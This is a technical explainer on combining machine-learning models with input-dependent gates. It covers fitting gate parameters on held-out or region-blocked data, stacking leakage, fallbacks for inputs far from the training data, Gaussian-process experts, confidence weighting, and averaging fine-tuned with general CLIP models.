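Distance is another input that changes between fitting and use. The exponential distance gate sets weights proportional to $\exp(a_k - b_k d_k(x))$, and fitting each $b_k$ requires examples at different distances. If $d_k$ is the distance to the nearest training example, it is exactly zero on all of model k's training data. The gradient for $b_k$ has $d_k$ as a factor, so it is also zero, and $b_k$ stays at its initial value.

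Suppose models A and B share one training set, and the fit gives $a_A - a_B = 1$. The table shows A's weight for three values of $b_A - b_B$.

| Difference in b | Weight at distance 0 | Weight at distance 1 | Weight at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

All three gates fit the training data equally well. They differ only on inputs outside it, which the gate is meant to handle.

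When the base models are trained on separate domains, the pooled training data does include large distances, but in-sample optimism makes the fitted b's too high. For example, two domains might lie at distance 4 from each other, with both a's set to zero and the same b for both models. Each model gives its own training labels a probability of nearly 1, and the other model gives them 0.5. Every increase in b improves the fit, so b grows without limit and the gate eventually gives all the weight to the nearer model.

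Now suppose that on held-out examples from its own domain, a model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 three times out of four and 0.1 the rest of the time. The best weight on that model is 0.625, which corresponds to b = 0.13. A gate with this b gives the nearer model a weight of 0.56 for an input at distance 1 from one domain and 3 from the other, whereas the gate fitted in-sample gives it practically 1.

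Even the better estimate is based on only two distances, about 0 and 4, and the exponential formula determines everything in between. Mahalanobis distance has a milder version of this problem. It is nonzero on the training data but covers only the range typical there, so the gate has to extrapolate beyond that range.

### Held-out sets, folds and leave-one-out

The simplest remedy is to set some labelled data aside, train the base models on the rest, and fit the gate to their predictions on the held-out part. This requires no extra training runs. It is also the only option when the base models came from someone else and can't be retrained, though the held-out set then has to be new labelled data. The drawback is that examples held out for the gate can't be used to train the base models. By default, AutoGluon holds out 20% of a table with 2,500 rows but only 1% of one with 250,000, which leaves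 500 and 2,500 rows for fitting the weights.

Out-of-fold predictions let every example be used both to train the base models and to fit the gate. One splits the data into, say, five folds and trains five copies of each base model, leaving out a different fold each time. Each copy then predicts the fold it was not trained on, so every training example gets a prediction from a copy that was not trained on it. One fits the gate to these predictions, then usually retrains the base models on all the data.

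The predictions still depend on the random split into folds. *A Robust Stacking Framework for Training Deep Graph Models* (2022) therefore repeats the procedure over several random partitions and averages each example's out-of-fold predictions, as AutoGluon does when it has enough time. Ten repetitions require ten times as much training.

Leave-one-out puts one example in each fold. The copies are then almost identical to the final model, but retraining every model once per example usually takes too much compute. Some models have shortcuts. In linear regression, for example, the left-out error is the ordinary error divided by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ measures how strongly example $i$ pulls the fitted line towards itself. This formula gives the 1.9 in the first table from a single fit.

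Yao and colleagues use a shortcut for leave-one-out prediction with Bayesian models, which represent their uncertainty by many sampled settings of the parameters. To remove the influence of example $i$, the method weights each setting in inverse proportion to the probability of $y_i$ under that setting, and smooths the largest weights to keep them stable. This often takes negligible computation compared with fitting the model. For data that arrives in time order, they instead predict each observation only from earlier ones.

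With any of these methods, if a copy trained without example i makes the prediction, $d_k(x_i)$ must be the distance to that copy's training data. Otherwise the example is its own nearest neighbour, and its distance is zero again.

### Holding out whole regions

Random folds remove the optimism but do little to help fit a distance gate, because an example held out at random usually has close neighbours that stay in the training set. For example, if 1,000 training inputs are spaced 0.01 apart from 0.01 to 10 and a random fifth are held out, about 96% of the held-out inputs still have a training input 0.01 away. Holding out all the inputs above 8 instead gives distances spread evenly from 0.01 to 2.

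In a linear regression, the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the input. By that measure, random folds would need more than 70,000 times as many examples as the block above 8 to estimate the effect of distance with the same precision.

The procedure is the same as with ordinary folds, except that each fold is a whole cluster of inputs, a domain or a period of time. For each fold, one retrains every base model on the remaining data, measures the distance from each held-out input to that data, and records the distances, predictions and labels. One then fits the a's and b's to the records from all the folds together.

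Less of this work is needed when the base models come from separate domains. Model 1 has never trained on domain 2, so its predictions there are already held out, at a real distance from its training data. Extra copies of each model are needed only for predictions on its own domain. Clusters within the domains still help fill in the intermediate distances.

The table compares the cost for five base models and 10,000 examples, with a final retraining on all the data wherever folds are involved.

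| Method | Models to train | Distances in the gate's fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| One held-out random sample | 5 | Small |
| Five random folds | 30 | Small |
| Leave-one-out without a shortcut | 50,005 | Smallest |
| Eight clusters held out in turn | 45 | Small to large |

Training with eight clusters takes little compute but provides only eight separate tests of extrapolation, however many examples each cluster contains. A cluster that is hard for reasons unrelated to distance can noticeably change the b's. Cluster size also determines how far the gate can learn to extrapolate, so the clusters should be sized to be about as far from the remaining data as the target is likely to be.

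Holding out groups also prevents a leak that random folds allow. If the same flat was sold twice, one sale may be in the training folds and the other in the held-out fold. The effect of such copies depends heavily on the type of model. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the rise in AUROC when training data included copies of 10% of the test rows, and divided the average rise by its standard deviation across datasets. The result was 0.44 for logistic regression, 1.01 for nearest-neighbour models and 1.11 for unrestricted decision trees. Weights fitted on data with duplicates would therefore again favour the models that memorise most.

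Ignoring time order has a modest effect on average. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, Roth compared random splits with splits that train on earlier data and test on later data, using equal amounts of training data. Random splits overstated AUC by 0.023 on average and by about 0.03 for electricity prices, but they overstated it on only 57% of the datasets. For click data grouped by advertisement, the overstatement was 0.01. These figures are for the accuracy of single models, and errors in a gate's b's could be larger or smaller.

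AutoGluon has supported this kind of splitting directly since 2026. In *Version 1.6.0*, a user can declare that the data has groups or a time order. For grouped data, every internal split then keeps each group entirely in either the training set or the validation set. For time-ordered data, every split validates only on data later than the training data.

### Retraining the base models afterwards

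A gate fitted to out-of-fold predictions bases its weights on copies of the base models that were each trained on only part of the data. Retraining the base models on all the data replaces those copies and usually improves the models a little, but not equally. A flexible model may gain a lot from the extra fifth of the data while a linear one hardly changes, and the weights still reflect how the two compared before retraining.

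With two features, training on all the data instead of four fifths of it also shortens nearest-neighbour distances by about 11%, so a b fitted on the copies is slightly too small for the final models. This matters little with five folds, but the change is much larger when whole regions are held out, because the final models have training data in regions where the copies had none. The gate remains valid only if accuracy depends on distance in the same way for the final models as for the copies.

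AutoGluon avoids the mismatch by keeping the copies. AutoGluon's *How It Works* describes how the system averages the predictions of all the copies of a model on new inputs, so it never has to retrain the model. Replacing the copies with one retrained model makes predictions 10 to 200 times faster, but usually slightly less accurate. According to AutoGluon's documentation, the retrained model is untested, because no data remains to score it on. A distance gate could also keep the copies and, for each one, compute the input's distance from that copy's own training data.

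### What the Super Learner result guarantees

Held-out fitting has a theoretical guarantee, best known from *Super Learner* (2007) by van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard. The paper compares the combination that cross-validation selects with the "oracle", the candidate with the lowest expected loss. Excess loss is the amount by which a candidate's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. For any small positive δ, the expected excess loss of the selected combination is at most 1 + δ times the oracle's, plus a term proportional to log N divided by the number of held-out examples, where N is the number of candidates.

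The logarithm is the useful part. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only triples the extra term, so it costs little to include many base models or many settings of a gate. A simpler bound shows why. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and measure N gates, fixed in advance, on m held-out examples. With 95% probability, every measured loss is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/0.05)}{2m}}$$

of its true value. For 100 gates and 10,000 examples this is 0.02, so the gate with the lowest measured loss is at most 0.04 worse than the best of the 100. With 500 examples the guarantee weakens to 0.18, which is useless for most purposes (though the typical error is far smaller than this worst case).

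The Super Learner result requires a bounded loss and a number of candidates that grows no faster than some power of the number of examples. It also compares candidates trained on part of the data, so it doesn't cover the retraining step. Most importantly here, it assumes that all the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the loss is measured on that same distribution. Wakayama and Sugasawa prove a similar result for weights that vary with the input, under the same assumption.

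A distance gate can satisfy this guarantee and still be useless on a shifted target. If the source distribution contains no distant inputs, gates with very different values of b have the same expected loss on it, so they satisfy the guarantee equally well.

### Leakage that survives out-of-fold predictions

Out-of-fold predictions can reveal the labels. For example, suppose a base model ignores the input and predicts the average training label, and the data has five examples with labels 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. Leaving out an example with label 0 gives a prediction of 3/4, and leaving out one with label 1 gives 2/4. A second model that learns the rule "answer 0 if the base prediction is above 0.6, and 1 otherwise" is right on all five examples. Once the base model trains on all the data, it predicts 0.6 for every input, so the rule always answers 1.

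With five large folds this leak is much weaker, because all the examples in a fold get the same prediction. A weighted sum with non-negative weights can't exploit the leak, because the leaked signal is negatively correlated with the label, but a flexible model that takes base predictions as inputs can. A distance gate is fairly safe, because its distances contain no labels and it has few parameters to fit.

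AutoGluon's developers call the general problem stacked overfitting. AutoGluon stacks models in several layers, with flexible models taking the previous layer's out-of-fold predictions as inputs. The developers warn in the documentation that this can "fail drastically and produce unreliable validation scores". AutoGluon therefore runs a test called dynamic stacking before the real training. It holds out a ninth of the data, trains on the rest, and turns stacking off if the held-out results show stacked overfitting. By default, the test takes a quarter of the available time.

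AutoGluon added dynamic stacking in *Version 1.0.0* in 2023, together with a new selection of models. With both changes, it beat version 0.8 in 75% of comparisons, but the release notes don't separate their effects. The current documentation, AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.fit*, lists dynamic stacking as automatic in the presets for best, high and good quality, so the developers evidently still consider the risk real.

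Roth, by contrast, expected out-of-fold stacking to inflate AUC by at least 0.3 on the standardised scale above, but found −0.22, meaning that stacking made the estimates slightly too cautious. It was the only leakage type whose predicted inflation did not appear at all, and Roth concludes that stacking is safe. The two positions can be reconciled, because an average over many datasets can be slightly negative even if stacking fails badly on a few of them, and a check like AutoGluon's is meant for those few. A leak also has more chances to do harm in several layers of flexible models than in a single weighted sum.

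Stacking several layers may not be worth the risk. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PSEO*, note that AutoGluon's best-quality mode stops at two layers, and that in another system, LightAutoML, a second layer consistently helped only in multiclass classification.

Xu and colleagues also describe how one base model can dominate a stack: if its predictions are very close to the training labels, a weighted combination may give it a weight near 1 and then do badly on test data. Their remedy drops base models at random during fitting, and drops those with the lowest loss most often. The probability of dropping model i is

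$$\gamma_0\, \frac{L_{\min}}{L_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the model's loss, $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss of any model and $\gamma_0$ is the chosen dropout rate. With a rate of 0.4 and losses of 0.1 and 0.4, the better model is absent from 40% of the fits and the worse one from 10%. Averaging the fits then spreads the weight. On 80 datasets, the full system had the best average test rank of 16 methods, 2.96. It also selects the base models and tunes the number of layers, so dropout is only one possible reason for that rank.

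### Overfitting the held-out data

Held-out data loses its value as a test once someone has used it to choose weights. *Q(D)O-ES* (2023) compares several ways of combining models after an automated search. On the validation data, none of the ensembles did worse than the best single model on any dataset, and the paper describes generalizing from validation to test data as the main difficulty. It suggests that a hold-out of only 33% may be part of the reason.

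The risk of overfitting also depends on the metric. *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML* (2023) tests a search method that repeatedly tries random sets of weights and moves towards the best ones. It worked well for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the classes, but overfitted for AUC until countermeasures were added. Both papers concern fixed weights, which have less freedom to overfit than a gate.

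Roth's figures show roughly how large the problem was in 2026. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised the reported AUC by an average of 0.040 over picking one at random and scoring it by cross-validation. Roth estimates that around 90% of the rise was luck at the typical dataset size of about 1,900 examples. With 10,000 examples the rise was nearly the same, 0.039, but about 90% of it reflected real differences between the models.

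The same applies to a gate's settings, such as the distance measure, the number of neighbours or the strength of a penalty. If these are chosen by their held-out score, a fair estimate of the gate's accuracy requires a separate test set, or an outer round of cross-validation that repeats all the choices in every fold.

### Why a shifted target needs its own labels

Even unlimited held-out data from the source domains can't show which model will remain accurate elsewhere. Take the rule $y = x^2$ again, with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model A is the best straight line, $x - 1/6$. Model B has the right shape but is always 0.08 too high.

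| | Straight line | Right shape, 0.08 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on source inputs | 0.0056 | 0.0064 |
| Squared error at x = 3 | 38 | 0.0064 |
| Best fixed weight on source inputs | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The line performs better on source data, and more source data only makes that result more certain. At x = 3, the combination weighted to perform best on source data is off by 3.3, whereas model B alone is off by 0.08. The held-out fitting was done correctly, but the source loss depends only on the models' predictions between 0 and 1, so it contains no information about x = 3.

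Base models that agree on source data make this worse. Mohammad (2026) points out in *CORE-STACK+* that image models with similar designs or training data often make nearly identical out-of-fold predictions, so tiny changes in those predictions lead to very different weights. This instability is mostly harmless on the source data, because moving weight between two models that agree hardly changes the result. But the two models may disagree on a shifted target, and then the split of weight between them affects the result even though it is close to arbitrary.

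Holding out whole regions helps to the extent that moving between source regions resembles moving to the target. In the example, one could train both kinds of model on inputs below 0.7 and test them between 0.7 and 1, where the line's error would already grow faster. But the method can't test for a kind of shift that the source data doesn't contain or detect that the label rule has changed.

A labelled probe, a small labelled sample from the target distribution, measures how well the models perform where the combination will be used. In the example with $y = x^2$, one labelled input at 3 is enough to show that the line is wrong there. Real differences between models are smaller and take more labels to detect. Suppose one classifier is right on 90% of target inputs and another on 80%, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of inputs. The measured difference then has a standard error of 4.4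 percentage points with 100 labelled examples and almost 10 points with 20, so 100 labels would usually identify the better classifier but 20 often wouldn't.

A probe of that size is too small to fit a flexible gate, but it can be used to correct one, for example by fitting a single multiplier for all the b's while keeping their ratios from the source data. The multiplier would rise if the models lose accuracy faster with distance on the probe than they did on the held-out regions. Cross-validation within the probe can then test whether the corrected gate beats equal weights on the target.

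AutoGluon's tutorial similarly suggests that users supply their own validation data when the test data will come from a different distribution. With the right option, the system still trains the base models by cross-validation on the source data and uses the supplied examples only to fit the ensemble's weights and calibrate its probabilities. The documentation also warns that the ensemble may overfit those examples, so users have to keep some target labels out of the fitting.

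## Inputs far from every model's training data

A gate's weights sum to one at every input, so they show which base model's training data is nearest to x but not whether it is near. In the exponential distance gate with two models, both a's at zero and both b's at 1, an input at distances 1 and 3 from the two training sets gives the nearer model a weight of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. An input at distances 9 and 11 gives it the same weight, because the weight depends only on the difference between the distances.

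Density weights can mislead even more, because they often become more one-sided as x moves away from all the data. In the earlier example, with training inputs from N(5, 3.5²) and N(15, 3.5²), model 2 gets almost all the weight at x = 30 only because x is 4.3 standard deviations from the mean of model 2's training inputs and 7.1 from the mean of model 1's.

### Why the widest training data wins in the tails

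Near the data, density weighting avoids the bias of inverse-distance weighting towards models with scattered training inputs. Further out, the bias returns. Let a narrow model have training inputs from N(0, 1) and a wide model from N(3, 2²). The log of the wide model's density divided by the narrow model's is

$$\log\frac{D_{\text{wide}}(x)}{D_{\text{narrow}}(x)} = \tfrac38 x^2 + \tfrac34 x - 1.82.$$

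| Input x | Weight on the narrow model | Weight on the wide model |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| −3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| −4 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At x = −4, the wide model gets 0.77 of the weight, even though the centre of its data is 7 away and the centre of the narrow model's data is only 4 away. Measured in standard deviations, the wide model is closer, at 3.5 against 4. The x² term is positive whenever one model's data has the larger spread, so that model gets most of the weight far enough out in both directions, wherever the centres are. A fixed preference for the narrow model only moves the point where this starts. Setting z to 0.9 for the narrow model moves it from about −3.4 to −4.4.

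If both distributions are normal, the gate is right in one sense, because an input at −4 is more likely to have come from the wide domain. But with 1,000 training examples for each model, the expected number below −4 is 0.03 for the narrow model and 0.2 for the wide one. The data therefore contains almost no evidence about the tails, and the ratio comes from the assumed formula. After a distribution shift, x may not have come from either domain.

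### Falling back when no model is near

A simple fix is to add a small constant γ to every density, as Chan and van der Schaar do, which has the same effect as the uniform term in the density rule. The weights barely change where the densities are much larger than γ and become nearly equal where the densities are much smaller. At x = 30, model 2's density is about 0.000012, and its weight is 0.999 with γ = 10⁻⁸, 0.93 with 10⁻⁶ and 0.53 with 10⁻⁴.

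The choice of γ matters less than it might seem from these numbers, because a normal density falls so fast. Lowering γ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ only moves the point where it equals model 2's density from 3.8 to 5.7 standard deviations. The units of the inputs matter more. Measuring one input in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100, and doing so for six inputs divides it by a trillion. It is therefore safer to set γ from the densities of held-out source inputs, for instance at the value that 99% of them exceed.

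Equal weights are a neutral choice, but the prediction can still be poor. The two straight lines fitted to $y = x^2$, one on inputs from 0 to 1 and the other on inputs from 2 to 3, predict 9.8 and 43.8 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Their average is off by 73, while the line fitted on the nearer inputs is off by 56. Non-negative weights that sum to one can't raise the prediction above 43.8.

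A second option is to keep the total density, $\sum_j p_j(x)$, as a warning signal. Normalising the weights divides by this total and so discards it. Chan and van der Schaar demonstrated its use on their sine curve by moving the centres of the two training distributions from 5 and 15 to 0 and 20. At x = 10, the weights are 0.5 each in both versions, but the total density falls from 0.082 to 0.0038, a factor of about 21. With the new centres, neither network was accurate around 10, and the low density marked the region where the ensemble went wrong. A system can report this total next to each prediction, or abstain below a threshold and pass the case to a person.

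If the system has to return a prediction, it can use a default model, such as the average label, a simple regression or a general model trained on broad data. The default enters the gate as one more model, with a constant score instead of one that falls with distance. In the distance gate above, a default with a score of −4 gets a weight of 0.04 when the other models are at distances 1 and 3, and 0.99 when they are at 9 and 11. One can fit this score together with the a's and b's, using labels from held-out regions.

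A constant score is not enough if the gate is an ordinary neural network, because the other scores may keep growing as x moves away from the data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved the same problem for the classes of a single classifier. They added a "none of these" class whose score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's last features, while the ordinary class scores are linear in those features. For example, with a single feature z, an ordinary class might score 3z and the extra class 0.1z². At z = 2 the ordinary class scores higher, 6 to 0.4, but at z = 100 the extra class does, 1,000 to 300. The same construction could give a neural gate a default model, although Rashid and colleagues did not test that. They also trained the extra class on a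 separate set of unfamiliar examples, to make it respond to inputs only moderately far from the data.

### Gaussian-process experts

Some models need no patch, because their own predictions return to a default away from the data. A Gaussian process is a regression model that gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. It starts from a prior mean and a prior variance, and a function called the kernel, $k(x, x')$, sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Training data then reduces the variance:

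$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf k(x)^\top (K + s I)^{-1}\, \mathbf k(x).$$

Here $k(x,x)$ is the prior variance, $\mathbf k(x)$ holds the kernel values between x and each training input, K holds those between pairs of training inputs, and s is the variance of the label noise.

The most common kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$ for two inputs at distance d. The length scale ℓ sets how fast the influence of a training point fades. With a single training point and a noise variance of 0.01, the variance at distance d from that point is $1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}/1.01$. This is 0.01 at the training point and 0.98 two length scales away, close to the prior variance of 1.

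Training a standard Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, which in practice limited it to around 10,000 examples in 2015. A common workaround is to split the data, train a small process (an expert) on each part, and multiply their predicted distributions. Multiplying the distributions adds their precisions (inverse variances), which makes the combined prediction overconfident far from the data. For example, if a hundred experts each have a variance of 0.98 because their training data provide almost no information about an input x, their combined variance is still about 0.01.

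Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, therefore raised each expert's distribution to a power, its strength:

$$\beta_k(x) = \tfrac12\big(\log \sigma_0^2 - \log \sigma_k^2(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance. The strength is the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, that the expert's training data brings about at x. With a prior variance of 1, an expert with a local variance of 0.01 has a strength of 2.3, and one with 0.98 has a strength of 0.01. The combined precision and mean are

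$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\sigma_k^2}\, \mu_k.$$

If every strength is close to zero, the combined precision is also close to zero. Two experts that each have a variance of 0.98 then give a combined variance of nearly 50, although the prior variance is only 1. Cao and Fleet avoided this in their experiments by rescaling the strengths to sum to one. The combination then returns to the prior because each expert does.

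The robust Bayesian committee machine, which Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, introduced, doesn't rescale the strengths but adds the prior as a further term:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\sigma_k^2} + \frac{1 - \sum_k \beta_k}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

The formula for the mean stays the same, with a prior mean of zero. Far from all the data, if two experts each have a strength of 0.01, each gets about 1% of the weight and the prior gets the other 98%. The prior therefore acts as the default model, and the experts' variances determine its weight without any extra setting.

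The table shows the combined variance for two experts when the prior variance is 1.

| Variances of the two experts | Plain product | Generalised product, rescaled strengths | Robust committee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.98 (far from both) | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 and 0.98 (near one) | 0.0099 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 (near both) | 0.0050 | 0.010 | 0.0022 |

Both refinements handle inputs far from the data correctly, but each has a fault near the data. If the two experts have independent information about x, the right variance in the last row is about 0.005. The generalised product gives twice that, because its strengths sum to one however many experts have relevant data. The committee machine gives less than half the right variance, because a strength of 2.3 counts the same evidence more than twice.

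Cao and Fleet combined 512 experts, each trained on 256 random examples, to predict a simulated robot arm's position. Equal weights gave an error of 0.63, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. The plain product gave 0.54, the generalised product 0.35, and a weighted sum with the same entropy-based weights as the generalised product 0.52. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training data, so this result doesn't show how well the fallback works.

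Deisenroth and Ng trained models on the first two million flights in a record of US air traffic and used them to predict the delays of the next 100,000. The typical error was 34.4 minutes for the robust committee machine. It was 35.5 minutes for both the plain product and the generalised product with equal strengths, because equal strengths leave the predicted mean unchanged. The older Bayesian committee machine, which gives every expert a strength of 1 and then corrects for the prior, had an error of 55.8 minutes, which Deisenroth and Ng attribute to weak experts. The robust committee machine's entropy-based strengths therefore reduced the older machine's error by about 21 minutes, but improved on the plain product by only about a minute.

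*Healing Products of Gaussian Processes* (2021) later found that the robust committee machine with entropy-based strengths produced erratic means and variances in the zone between data and no data, even with 20 points per expert. The paper recommends a generalised product that concentrates the weight on the few experts with the lowest variance, which gave sensible predictions with only two points per expert. In *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models*, Ong, Barucca and colleagues (2026) still credit the committee machine with better behaviour where data is sparse. They prefer the generalised product because its experts can each learn their own kernel settings, while the committee machine needs one shared prior. Their correction for the generalised product's inflated variances reduced the calibration error by an average of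 12%, but the negative log-likelihood by only 2.3%.

### What depends on the kernel

The variance formula contains the training inputs but not their labels, so the strength $\beta_k$ measures distance from the training data. The kernel determines what counts as far. With the single training point from before, the strength at an input 3 units away is practically zero if the length scale is 1, but 1.2 if it is 10. Labels affect the strength indirectly, because practitioners normally fit the length scale to them. An expert trained on a smooth stretch of the function may learn a long length scale and keep its influence well into a region where the function is rough.

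With some kernels, the prediction never returns to the prior. The linear kernel $k(x, x') = x x'$ describes straight lines through the origin, and its variance grows as x² both before and after training. With one training point at x = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the prior variance is 101 times the variance after training, so the strength is 2.3 at every input. That is correct if the function really is such a line, but if it isn't, the expert still extrapolates with full strength.

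A periodic kernel treats inputs one full period apart as identical, which is sometimes correct. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) studies a law that repeats every 2π, with training inputs between 1 and 4.84. An input at 9 is outside that range but has the same answer as an input at 2.72, which is inside it. More than half of the distant test inputs had a counterpart in the training range like this. On average, they were further from the training data (1.16) than the inputs with undetermined answers (0.82), so a distance threshold would tend to reject the wrong inputs. Models that have not learned the period would probably fail on both kinds, though, so abstaining is still sensible for them.

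The fallback is also only as good as the prior. For house prices, a prior mean of zero is absurd unless one first subtracts the average price from every label. Cao and Fleet caution that, although a strength near zero shows that an expert adds nothing, a high strength doesn't prove its prediction right, because the kernel may be wrong for the problem. In their tests with RBF kernels, the strength was reliable.

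### Weighting by a model's own confidence

Most neural networks have no such variance, but classifiers return probabilities, so an ensemble can weight each network by its confidence without using training data or a distance measure. However, this can favor a network whose training data is far from the input. Suppose a network trained near x gives its answer a probability of 0.8, while another, trained far from x, gives a different answer a probability of 0.9999. Weights inversely proportional to entropy give the second network 99.8% of the total.

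Such confidence is common far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. As x moves outwards along a straight line from the origin, it eventually enters one last region and stays there. Each class score then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit (unless two classes have exactly the same rates, which is unlikely). With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network's confidence is 0.73 at a distance of 2, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20.

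Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, doesn't help. If the constant is 10, the network reaches the same confidence at ten times the distance. Networks made of RBF units instead return nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without bound, which pixel values can't, although Hein and colleagues could still construct noise images that produced high confidence. Rashid and colleagues point out that the result also doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, because rescaling the features keeps the class scores bounded. Most language models use layer normalisation, so their confidence far from the data need not approach 1, but it isn't guaranteed to fall either.

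For inputs closer to the training data, a model's confidence carries some of the same information as distance. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that adding a simple feature distance, measured to the centre of each class, to an image classifier's confidence did not help to detect its errors. The rank correlation between the two signals was about 0.39, and the paper suggests that the rest of the distance signal may have been mostly noise. It doesn't claim that stronger distance measures would fail too. The result also concerns detecting one model's errors, which is a different task from ranking models with different training data.

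Chan and van der Schaar tested confidence weights as a baseline for that ranking task, using ten digit classifiers each trained mostly on one digit, and report that the baseline failed. A likely reason is that a classifier trained almost entirely on sevens labels most images as sevens with high confidence.

Agreement between models is not a safe substitute for individual confidence. In *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe how a handful of networks can agree by chance far from the data, which makes the ensemble look certain. They train the networks to disagree on inputs drawn from the whole input space, as far as this doesn't harm accuracy on the training distribution. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) presents a method that reduces the probability of classes on which the members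 disagree. It applies the same factors to every member, so it can't favour the one with relevant training data, and it changes very little where the members agree by chance.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also found no benefit from weighting language models by their own outputs. Yunis trained six small models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which shares much of the vocabulary but covers very different topics. The output-based weights changed at every token (a word or part of a word). The loss was 7.68 with equal weights, 7.69 with weights based on each model's entropy, and 7.67 with weights based on how far each model departed from the average prediction. These differences are within the variation between runs, about 0.02 to 0.03. Yunis suspects that low entropy or strong disagreement can equally well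 mean a correct prediction or a wrong one.

The experiment is weaker evidence against confidence weights than it seems. As printed, the formula gives more weight to models with higher entropy, which are the less confident ones. Yunis also tried temperatures of up to 100, at which the weights are almost equal, so a tuned rule could hardly do worse than equal weights. All six models were trained on the same stories, so none had training data closer to Wikipedia than the others, and a distance gate would also have given them equal weights.

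### Familiar inputs with a new label rule

None of these signals detects a change in the relationship between inputs and labels if the inputs still look familiar. Suppose house prices fall by 30% after the base models were trained. A flat that would have sold for 300,000 euros now sells for 210,000, but its size, age and location are the same. Its distance from the training data is small, the total density is high, and the variance from a Gaussian-process expert is low. The gate therefore does not fall back, and every base model still predicts about 300,000.

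Adding a model trained after prices fell doesn't solve the problem. If the same kinds of flats sell before and after, the old and new models have equal training densities everywhere, and a distance gate averages their predictions to 255,000 euros, which is wrong for both periods. New labels make the change quick to detect. If the old model's errors have a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, a sale at 210,000 is 4.5 standard deviations from its prediction. One such sale could be a fluke, but ten averaging 210,000 would show that prices had changed and that the new model should get nearly all the weight.

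## Combining a general model with a fine-tuned one

Fine-tuning a broadly trained model on one dataset results in two base models with very different training data. The fine-tuned copy is usually better on inputs like those in that dataset and often worse than the original on everything else, so a gate is a natural way to combine them.

Most of the research uses CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web and released in 2021. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and choosing the best match, so it needs no training on the task. Researchers fine-tune it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and test it on five shifted versions. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered in the same way as the originals. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch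 contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects against varied backgrounds and from odd angles, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older network misclassified.

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), fine-tuning a large CLIP model raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its mean accuracy on five test sets with shifted distributions from 73.4% to 68.6%. ImageNet accuracy is a poor indicator of this loss. In a smaller CLIP model, changing the learning rate moved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy on the shifted sets by as much as 8.

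### Fixed averages of outputs and parameters

The simplest remedy is a fixed average of the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues instead average the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the two networks, and call the method WiSE-FT. If the general model has parameters $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned one $\theta_1$, the combined model has parameters

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

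Averaging the two models' weights produces a single network, which takes no more compute to run than either original. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, this is the same as averaging the models' class scores. That equivalence isn't guaranteed if fine-tuning changed every layer. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch gives a classifier no better than chance, but it works here because the fine-tuned model started from the general one, and accuracy happens to stay high all along the line between their weights.

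With α = 0.5, the large model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, beating both original models on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the target, but leave open how to find the best α for a particular target.

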